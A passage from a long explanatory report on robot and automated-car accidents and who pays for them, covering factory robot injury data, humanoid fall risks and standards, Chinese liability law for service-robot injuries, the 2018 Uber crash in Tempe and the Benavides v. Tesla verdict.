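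Maintenance is dangerous because it takes a person past the robot's safeguards. Of the 17 descriptions that give the type of maintenance, 12 concern clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. In each of these jobs, the robot may have stopped only because it is waiting for a signal, and the repair itself can trigger that signal. Layne describes one worker who died after a light sensor was accidentally tripped, and another who was crushed by a driverless forklift that restarted while he was removing debris from it. The established precaution is lockout, in which the worker shuts off the power and padlocks the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. Lockout works only if the worker uses it, and a worker who wants to get a stopped production line running again has a reason to skip it.

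The best newer figures cover injuries, which are far more common than deaths. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims. About 85 percent were for minor injuries that needed only medical care or at most a week off work. Contact with an object or equipment caused 58 percent, and the rest were mainly strains and falls, such as a back injury from loading parts. In 202 cases the robot had no power. The paper does not report how many of the injured were doing maintenance, although industrial machinery mechanics made 5 percent of the claims.

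The reviewers classed 76 percent of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but this does not show that cobots cause most injuries. They used that label for jobs such as welding, assembly and material handling, and the data begin years before cobots were common. Claims fell by 51 percent over the period, even though the number of robots was growing. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, which is plausible, but American workplace injuries of all kinds also became much rarer in the same years. The number of injuries per robot would be better evidence, but it cannot be calculated from the claims data alone.

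Suresh and colleagues cite a study of reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, that identified 77 robot-related incidents with severe injuries between 2015 and 2022.

### Who pays for a factory injury

An injured American worker's first source of compensation is workers' compensation, insurance that state law requires most employers to carry. It covers medical bills and part of the lost wages regardless of fault, so even a worker who climbed over a robot's safety fence can usually collect. In exchange, the worker generally gives up the right to sue the employer, except in narrow cases such as deliberate harm. English law has no such exchange, so a worker in England can sue a careless employer.

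The payments can be small compared with what a jury might award. The Ohio claims cost $7,718 on average, and the only one for death benefits came to $154,863. Six workers left permanently unable to work accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total. Compensation also doesn't cover pain and suffering. Badly injured workers and bereaved families therefore have a strong reason to sue someone other than the employer, most obviously the company that made the robot or the one that installed it.

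Williams's family sued Litton, arguing that the machine lacked adequate safety measures, such as a warning that the arm was approaching. In 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million (Mitchell, 2018, *Liability in robotics*). Ford ran the plant and controlled Williams's working conditions, but workers' compensation law protected it from a suit by the family. The jury may well have been right about Litton, but the law directed the claim at a company that was not present on the day rather than at Ford, which could have stopped the robot before anyone entered the racks.

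The manufacturer is not always the best party for an injured worker to sue. It supplies the arm without a gripper, a task or a fence, and many of the dangers arise only when an integrator sets the arm up for use. The two parts of ISO 10218 divide the safety work between manufacturer and integrator, which helps a court decide who was responsible for a missing safeguard. If a factory installs the robot itself, there may be no outside integrator to sue, and a worker hurt by a badly designed cell may receive only workers' compensation.

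Wanda Holbrook was repairing robots at a Michigan factory in 2015 when one of them crushed her head. Her husband sued five companies that had designed, built or installed the equipment. Mitchell reports that all five blamed Holbrook's negligence and that the case was still pending in 2018. A victim's carelessness matters far more in such a suit than in a compensation claim, since it can reduce or defeat the award. Because so many victims were doing maintenance, makers and integrators will often be able to cite a failure to lock out the machine. The counterargument is that these companies know how maintenance workers behave under pressure and should design for it.

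In the Ohio data, 98 claims came from temporary workers whom an agency had placed in manufacturing. The agency employed them, but the factory controlled the robot and the workspace. Workers' compensation law often prevents an injured worker from suing either company, even if each left the safety training to the other.

### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

Every protection described so far brings the robot to a stop. A conventional arm bolted to the floor has brakes that hold it when the power goes off, so cutting the power makes it safe. But a two-legged robot must constantly adjust its balance to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that cutting power to its motors causes a fall that may be more dangerous than the original hazard.

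A 70-kilogram humanoid robot whose center of mass is 0.9 meters above the floor releases about 620 joules when it falls, nearly 400 times what the specification's contact rule allows a chest to absorb. A person underneath would absorb only part of that energy, but no padding or speed limit could reduce that part to the limit for a cobot.

A category 0 emergency stop cuts a machine's power at once, while a category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt. Agility Robotics, an American company, has given its two-legged warehouse robot Digit a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay powered after someone presses the emergency button until the robot can stop gently and safely.

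Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of the Digit robot whose safety controller was external, so a communication failure could make the robot fall over. The newer version carries a separate safety computer on board, which can take over if the main control software fails. A controlled stop is still vulnerable because, unlike a power cut, it needs the motors, sensors and balance software to work when something has already gone wrong. Workers also have to learn that the robot may keep moving for a while after they press the stop button.

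The simplest way to protect people from a falling humanoid is to keep them farther away. Synapticon, which sells safety technology for robots, proposes in its *POSITRON Whitepaper* adding a term to the separation formula for the area that a falling humanoid would sweep. For a robot 1.7 meters tall that toppled at full length, the 1.2 meters in the earlier example would become about 2.9 meters. But companies want humanoids for jobs among people and objects. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the robotics executive Melonee Wise objects that a robot will struggle to do work that requires contact if its safety depends on never touching anything.

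No existing international standard resolves this. According to the proposal for a new one, published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for personal care and service robots does not cover industrial sites. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, which takes part in the working group, states that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to publication in 2028. During 2026 the text reached the committee-draft stage, at which national standards bodies send comments, but it had not been published as a standard by December.

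The draft scope leaves large gaps. According to ISO, it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and a second part on installing the robots will follow. The draft also excludes any robot whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. The standard would therefore not cover a humanoid that a person steers from another room, although such a robot could fall on a worker just as hard as one that steers itself.

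China has moved faster. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on April 1, 2027, and recommend a top speed of 0.5 meters per second near people, according to the Beijing Daily article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). This may be too fast under the contact rule, which would limit a 70-kilogram humanoid to about 0.35 meters per second if it struck a person's chest with its whole mass moving as one. However, the rule was made for arms on a fixed base, and a humanoid whose joints gave way on impact would hit less hard. On December 2, 2026, the Chinese industry ministry announced plans for nine more standards, which would be mandatory, and allowed a week for comments. The list includes electrical and mechanical safety, as the Xinhua reporters 周 and 张 (2026) note in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, though a standard on ethical design received most of the attention.

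## Service and humanoid robots among the public in China

Robots in China now deliver food and perform martial arts in restaurants and shopping malls, often within reach of small children. Unlike factories, these places can't train the people around the robots or keep strangers out. Hire firms supply many of the performing robots. Legal Daily's *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026) reports that China had 153,000 companies connected with robot hire in April 2026, and that 38,200 such companies registered in 2025. The figures come from a database of business registrations, so they probably include many firms that rarely hire out a robot.

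Chinese law, like the law elsewhere, treats a robot as a thing. Zheng Fei, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in People's Daily's *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026) that a robot cannot be liable for an injury and that responsibility depends on what caused it. Four recent accidents that injured children show how hard it can be to establish the cause.

### Four accidents

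In March 2024 a delivery robot knocked over a child under four who was running about in a restaurant in Chaozhou, in the southern province of Guangdong. The child suffered a cut at the left eyebrow. The restaurant paid part of the medical costs and waived the meal bill, but the family wanted more than 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400) and sued. They argued that the restaurant had no safety signs and too little protection. The restaurant replied that its employees had repeatedly asked the mother to watch her child. The district court found that the restaurant had not proved it took adequate care and that the child's guardian had also been careless. It ordered the restaurant to bear half the loss.

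In November 2025, a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the upper lip during a kindergarten visit to the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. The staff member demonstrating the robot had misjudged the safe distance. The museum and its operating company arranged for people to accompany the girl to several medical institutions. Her parents settled more than nine months later, on terms the museum would not disclose to Yicai, which examined the accident in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026).

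In March 2026, four humanoid robots were performing on a stage in a shopping mall in Linyi, Shandong province. Staff had put up a cordon and told the crowd several times to keep back, but some children climbed over it to touch the robots. One robot struck a boy during a martial arts routine. Liu Xiaocheng, who runs robot hire in the province and whose company supplied the robots, told Legal Daily that the robot could not break off the routine in time once it had received the command. The company paid all of the boy's medical and nutrition costs.

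In June 2026 a two-year-old girl crouched to play with a robot dog outside a robot shop in Wuhan, and the robot ran into her forehead. Her family said that another child was steering it and that no employee had warned them. A shop assistant told People's Daily that staff normally stand beside any child at the controls and ask children to keep their distance. The assistant did not know exactly what had happened that day. The shop said it would put up a fence and mark a separate area for trying the robots.

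Only the Chaozhou accident is known to have led to a court judgment. The payment in Linyi and the settlement in Xiangyang show what companies were willing to pay, and a court might have ordered more or less. Liu says that hire firms mostly accept full responsibility after an accident to avoid disputes and keep their customers.

The degree of human control also varied widely. A delivery robot normally drives itself between tables, while in Wuhan a child was apparently at the controls. The operator in Linyi could start the routine but not interrupt it quickly enough, so human control largely ended when the routine began. Cutting the power mid-kick might only have made the humanoid fall.

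### How the Civil Code divides the loss

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, contains general rules on injuries that courts apply to robots. Under Article 1165, people by default pay for harm they cause through their fault. Other articles specify when someone else must pay instead or as well.

The employer is often the easiest party to identify. Under Article 1191, China's employer liability rule, an employer cannot avoid liability by showing that it chose and trained its workers carefully. It can recover what it paid from a worker only if the worker acted deliberately or with gross negligence. In the Xiangyang accident, the girl's parents could have used this article to claim against whichever company employed the demonstrator. They would have had to show that the demonstrator was at fault, but letting a robot kick within reach of a five-year-old is strong evidence of that.

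Article 1191 is much less useful when no worker was operating the robot. The Chaozhou family relied instead on the venue's duty of safety. Organizers of public events and businesses that run places open to the public, such as hotels, shopping malls and stations, must take reasonable steps to protect the people there. They are liable if they fail to do so and someone gets hurt.

Under this rule, the family did not have to establish why the robot had failed to avoid a running child. The restaurant lost because it lacked evidence that it had taken care. Xie Zefen, the judge who handled the case, later advised businesses to put up clear warning signs, plan the robot's routes sensibly, inspect it regularly, train their staff and tell customers where it travels, none of which requires understanding the robot's software.

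The family bore the other half of the loss because a guardian's carelessness reduces a child's award. A court could have reasoned the same way if the child had collided with a waiter pushing a trolley, which is consistent with treating the robot as a tool. The result may still seem harsh, since small children run about in restaurants whether or not there are robots.

If an outsider causes the injury, however, the outsider pays, and a venue that neglected its duty of safety has only supplementary liability, which covers some of what the outsider cannot pay. Suppose a visitor to a mall shoves a robot into a child and causes 20,000 yuan of loss, but has only 5,000 yuan. If the court finds the mall liable for up to 6,000 yuan because of its poor precautions, the child receives 11,000 yuan and remains 9,000 short. The mall can then try to recover its payment from the visitor.

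In the view of Luo Sikai, a lawyer whom Yicai interviewed, the operating company would be directly liable for the Xiangyang accident if it employed the demonstrator, and the museum would have only the supplementary liability of a public venue. Liability for the Wuhan accident is less clear. If another child was steering the robot dog, that child's guardians would ordinarily be liable for the harm. But a shop that lets a child control its robot is more than a venue where an outsider caused an accident, because the decision to let the child drive could itself be the fault.

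An injured person can also bring a product liability claim against the maker or seller, but proving that the robot was defective is difficult. Chinese courts consider whether a product presents an unreasonable danger, and they have reached different conclusions about automatic braking systems in cars. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, describe a case in Taizhou in which the system could not detect certain targets in some situations. The court held that it was not defective because the manual clearly stated this limitation. In another case they discuss, the court found an electric car defective.

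The Taizhou reasoning is less convincing when the injured person is a bystander, because a car's owner can read the manual, but a family eating in a restaurant has not seen the robot's. A robot maker's warning to stay two meters away is useful only if the business running the robot enforces the distance. If courts accept such warnings as a complete defense, most of the responsibility for a robot's limitations will pass to restaurants, malls and rental companies.

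An accident at a technology fair in Shenzhen in November 2016 shows how difficult it can be to separate a product defect from an operator's mistake. An exhibitor's employee pressed forward instead of back, and the robot drove into a glass panel. The panel fell and broke, and a piece of glass cut a visitor's ankle. The maker said that the robot's quality was not at issue, and explained that its face mask had been open, which switched off its obstacle sensors, and that the employee had not pressed stop in time. The employee was plainly at fault, but the visitor could reasonably have asked why the robot could drive with its obstacle sensors off.

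When several parties independently contribute to one injury, Article 1172 makes each pay according to its share of the responsibility, or equally if the court cannot work out the shares. For example, an unstable robot, a hire firm that did not test it on the venue's floor, and an organizer who let the crowd stand too close could each contribute to the same injury.

### Hiring a robot with its operator, or without

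Liu says his company's contracts usually specify the payment and the length of the show but rarely who is responsible for an accident. Responsibility is therefore a question of law, and depends heavily on whether the hire firm sends a person with the robot.

A firm that hires out a robot with an operator is supplying equipment, operation and technical service together, according to Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, in Legal Daily. The operator remains the firm's employee while working at someone else's event, so under Article 1191 of the Civil Code the firm pays for harm caused by the operator mishandling the robot. Zhang thinks the organizer should bear the main responsibility if the harm was caused by an uneven or slippery floor or a missing barrier, and the manufacturer should bear it if the harm was caused by the robot's design or a failure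 to explain its limits.

In a bare hire, the customer receives only the robot and runs it. No employee of the hire firm is present to make a mistake, so a bystander would naturally claim against the customer. The hire firm could still be at fault if it handed over a robot it knew to be faulty or did not explain how to use it. The main risk falls on a different company in each kind of hire, even when the robot and its routine are the same.

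By this reasoning, the payment in Linyi was prudent but may not have been necessary. The company's staff had put up a cordon and repeated their warnings, and an operator who took proper care would not be at fault merely because the boy was hurt. But the company chose a routine that it could not interrupt and performed it in front of a crowd of children. Children predictably climb over cordons, so a judge could well have found the choice of routine careless.

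Disputes between the hire firm and its customer can be just as hard to settle. In December 2025 a hire firm provided a humanoid for a restaurant opening in Hangzhou, where it lost its balance on a red carpet, fell and smashed a drinks machine. The organizer blamed the operator, while the firm said it had asked in advance for a level surface. The contract did not cover the situation, and each side bore some of the loss.

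After a bare hire, a robot's owner may be no better able than a bystander to show what happened to it. A hire firm in Hunan province found a stiff joint in the arm of a humanoid returned in October 2025 and kept part of the deposit to pay for the repair. The customer said the joint had been stiff from the start, and sued. The firm's owner returned the money because his records were not good enough to prove otherwise.

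### The Supreme People's Court's Opinions

China has no dedicated AI law, but on September 7, 2026, its highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued guidance to judges on applying existing law to AI, titled *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law*. Most of the publicity about its 24 articles concerned cloned voices, faked images and false information generated by chatbots. The document's general rules on liability and its rules on AI products also apply to robots.

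Under Article 3, a court must apply the default fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code unless a statute expressly provides for strict liability or presumes that the defendant was at fault. In deciding fault, the court should consider how and where the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how much harm it could do. It should also consider what the developers and providers did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the result.

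The last factor matters especially for robots. A trained operator who can see the crowd and stop the machine has far more control than a customer who hired it that morning. A strict reading could also help the operator in Linyi, who had little control once the routine began, but it should not help the company that chose the routine.

Article 9 holds makers and sellers liable under product liability law when a defective AI product causes harm. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, explains that this covers AI in a physical form that can injure people directly, such as automated cars, while AI that only produces text or images generally comes under the fault rule. Robots clearly fall into the first category. Sun writes that a court deciding whether a product is defective should weigh its nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has over it.

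These criteria do not clearly settle how a court should rule. A robot that changes its behavior after sale is harder to test, which its maker could cite in its defense. But only the maker could have limited what the robot learns, and the user has less control than the user of an ordinary machine. The argument against the maker seems stronger, at least where it sells the robot for use among the public.

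The Opinions also apply existing law to automated and assisted driving. After an accident, judges should apply the ordinary traffic accident rules to the parties, and then product liability if a defect caused the accident. If a defect in an assisted car combines with the driver's carelessness, the victim can sue the driver and the manufacturer together, and Article 1172 divides the loss. According to the court's commentary, summarized in Yicai's *读懂最高法新规* (2026), this is particularly valuable when the driver has no money and the insurance is too small. Carmakers that exaggerate a car's automation can be liable to their customers, and drivers who fit devices to deceive the car's monitoring system can face criminal charges if this leads to a serious accident.

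Chinese commentators emphasize different purposes for liability rules. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), the Tsinghua University professor Shen Weixing welcomes the fault rule because companies without fault need not pay, so liability will not discourage innovation. According to *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), the court's account of the drafting, some reviewers within the court wanted to restrain AI companies' profit motive and make them take more responsibility for safety. For robots, the product liability rule serves that second aim better, but only if victims can prove a defect existed.

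### The company has the logs, and the victim has a video

People injured by robots struggle to prove both fault and causation because, as Zheng explains in People's Daily, companies hold the logs and the main technical data. If a robot hits a child, for example, a phone video usually cannot show whether the sensors missed the child, the operator sent the wrong command, or the business was using the robot somewhere it was not designed to work. The robot's logs might show which of these happened.

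After a road accident in China, the traffic police investigate and issue a written finding that divides responsibility. Luo points out in Yicai that robot accidents usually have no such trusted third party, so a victim who cannot reach a settlement has to go to court without an official account of what happened.

Article 17 of the Opinions gives parties some help with evidence. A party that cannot obtain evidence for objective reasons can ask the court to collect it, and the court can also do so on its own initiative where necessary. Under a further rule, if a party refuses without good reason to produce documents or electronic data it holds, the court may accept the other side's claim that the material is unfavorable to that party. Judges can also call on technical investigators and expert assistants to interpret the material. In traffic cases, they can require makers, sellers and operators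 to provide complete records of automated or assisted driving.

A company that deletes or withholds its logs now takes a risk in court. 程 (2026) observes in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* that the size of the risk will depend on how willing judges are to use the rule. The robot must also have kept a useful log for the rule to help. The manufacturer, rather than the hire firm that the family is suing, may hold the data. For a claim the size of the one in Chaozhou, expert analysis of the logs could cost more than the injury did.

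Some Chinese experts would go further and move part of the burden of proof to the company. Zheng suggests exploring this for highly technical cases where companies hold most of the evidence. The car industry researcher Ji Xuehong makes a similar proposal for automated driving in National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史* (2026), arguing that the better-informed party should have to prove more. He adds that the change would not always work against carmakers, since they could use their data to show that a driver failed to take over.

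The Supreme People's Court has already accepted this logic for copyright. Someone who sues an AI developer must first show that the system produced the disputed work and that the work is substantially similar to the original. If the developer denies infringement, it must then prove where its training data came from and how it trained and runs the model. The judge Li Jian explains in China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) that the developer bears this burden because outsiders cannot obtain the evidence. There seems to be little reason for a child with a head injury to face a heavier burden of proof than a novelist whose work has been copied.

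The best objection is that a company may be unable to explain an accident it was not responsible for. A small hire firm is especially vulnerable because it may understand the software no better than the victim. The burden should therefore fall on whichever company controls the data, usually the manufacturer, and only for facts the data could establish. European law now takes a similar approach to disclosure in product liability cases.

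Hangzhou, the home of several Chinese robot makers, is trying to make robots easier to trace. A city regulation in force since May 1, 2026 encourages companies to give a code to each robot with a physical body that they make, sell or use in the city. The code links to a record of the robot's production, sale, maintenance and disposal. This resembles the searchable record that the British Principles of Robotics recommended, except that it is not compulsory. An injured person could use the record to find out who made a robot and whether anyone had repaired it recently, but not what the robot detected just before it hit them, unless the companies also kept that data.

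### Insurance, operators and permits for shows

Insurance could pay victims without a long dispute over fault, but the Chinese market for it is very new. On April 17, 2026, the insurer PICC Property and Casualty made what Legal Daily describes as the country's first payout on insurance for robots of this kind. It paid 5,976.87 yuan after a robot belonging to a Shanghai rental platform fell over in use. The payout was for damage, so it gives little indication of how insurers would handle a claim for an injured child.

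Insurers also sell third-party liability cover for robots, which pays for injuries to other people and damage to their property. An employee of one insurer told Yicai that her company works mainly with leading manufacturers and negotiates terms case by case because it has no settled standards. Hire firms are keener to buy the cover, but few have done so. Luo adds that insurers have almost no past claims on which to base prices. New models appear quickly, and manufacturers may not want to share their data. Missing information also makes accidents hard to prove in court.

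Robot operators need no license. A former robot-rental worker, whom Yicai calls Li Tian, said that a quick learner could operate a common model after one or two hours, and that safety at a show depends largely on the operator's skill and experience. He would like operators to qualify for a license, as drone pilots do. Licensing might have helped in Xiangyang, where the demonstrator misjudged the distance, but it would have helped less in Linyi, where the robot did not stop in time.

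Zhou Di, an engineer who advises the science ministry, thinks organizers should not leave safety to an operator's judgment. He told Yicai that many shows do not reduce the robot's force or range of movement, because a weaker kick is less impressive. He recommends compulsory limits on both, solid barriers around any robot that kicks or swings its arms, and an emergency stop within easy reach. He warns against relying on the robot to avoid people, since a crowd can block its sensors and children move suddenly.

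Beijing's economic and technological development area has begun to regulate commercial robot performances. Under a trial scheme called "sandbox approval," which Yicai describes as reportedly the first of its kind in the country, officials supervise performances from start to finish. A safety officer attends, and an electronic fence keeps the robot inside its performance area. To prevent accidents like the one in Linyi, where the boy went to the robot, the scheme would also need a barrier that children cannot climb, or a robot that stops when a child climbs over.

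## Automated cars with a human driver on watch

Automated cars, like restaurant robots, operate among untrained members of the public, but at forty miles an hour or more rather than walking pace. Manufacturers have mostly relied on a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when the software fails. Two fatal crashes in the United States, in Arizona in 2018 and Florida in 2019, led to very different results for that person and for the company that developed the software.

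The car industry classifies automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, drawn up by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch constantly and is still driving. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car can drive without human help in the area and conditions it was designed for. Test cars don't fit the scale well. Uber intended the car in the Arizona crash to reach Level 4, but the software was unfinished, so the employee inside had to watch the road as closely as a Level 2 driver.

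### The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide, street-lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her. Uber's experimental software had been driving the car for 19 minutes, with Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, in the driver's seat.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but does not assign legal blame, obtained the car's data. The table is based on the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Most of the classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

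| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
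| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, but only from the movements of an object it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber knew that people crossed in such places, since it trained its test drivers to look out for them.

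The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision, then did nothing for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. The engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they delayed braking whenever avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 meters per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver that the pause had begun.

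If the danger remained after that second, the car was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The car was about 22 meters from her when the software recognized the emergency. If it had immediately braked at 7 meters per second squared, with brakes that reached full force instantly, it would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour. Under Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. The decision to suppress braking mattered, but less than the four seconds the software had already spent reclassifying her, because by the time it recognized the emergency it could do little within its own limits.

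The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its own software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British test center, Thatcham Research, reproduced the crash with a dummy on a closed course and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

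### The driver and the company

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez looking down toward the bottom of the center console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer too late to make a difference. Records from a streaming service showed a television program playing on her account throughout the trip.

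Her lawyers later said that the program was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at an Uber messaging app on a work phone on her knee. She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her. In each account, she was not watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

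Uber had made inattention more likely. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars. Uber banned drivers from using phones and had cameras that could have caught them doing so, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban, and fired nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked a recording of Vasquez, who had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

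The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to counter automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias. They also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber resumed testing nine months later with precautions it could presumably have taken earlier. It had restored the second employee, installed cameras that alerted a driver who looked away, and moved its radars to other frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

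The driver, Vasquez, was prosecuted, but Uber was not. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. Polk (2019), that county's chief prosecutor, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons. She returned the case to the first office and recommended expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Vasquez was then charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her alone in the car.

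Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported. As a result, no court decided whether the company's choices were negligent or its software was defective.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury did decide that kind of question about Tesla. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home to Key Largo using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Autopilot limited the speed to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit an SUV parked on the far side. The SUV struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

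The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued before the trial, lists the facts the two sides agreed on. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. He also accepted that stopping at signs was his job, not the car's.

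Other facts in the order counted against Tesla. The owner's manual described Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, as intended only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had 23 "strikeouts," in which the car disables Autopilot because the driver has ignored its warnings. He often got around this by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

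The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had separately concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. It also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading because the word suggests that the driver is not in control.

Tesla's best argument was that McGee could have caused the same crash in an ordinary car. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot had made him complacent. McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, which helps explain why he reached for the phone. But Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, acknowledged that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" or the on-screen message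 confused users.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's 33 percent share implies total compensatory damages of about $129 million. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it.

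Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where much of the argument is about the punitive damages. The plaintiffs went to trial only on strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, whereas punitive damages punish outrageous conduct. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise and limited government, argues in a brief supporting Tesla that the company cannot deserve punishment because it followed industry standards, kept improving its warnings and was less at fault than the driver. The brief relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash.

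That argument is stronger on the general law than on the facts of this crash. Industry standards for Level 2 systems require the driver to stay attentive, and Tesla had three months of data showing that McGee did not. Judges could easily differ on whether failing to act on such data is outrageous or merely careless.

The size of the award may be more vulnerable. Florida, joined by Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the award only if the court multiplied Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, which would give about $128 million. Three times the plaintiffs' full losses would be about $387 million, more than the jury awarded. The Washington Legal Foundation argues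 that the Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio here, which would leave about $43 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can end up taking the blame despite having had only limited control over what went wrong. This protects the technology and the company behind it. She named the idea after the front of a modern car, which crumples in a crash so that the people inside absorb less of the force. Her main examples were the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, investigators and journalists focused on the mistakes of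 operators or pilots whose instruments were giving them confusing information.

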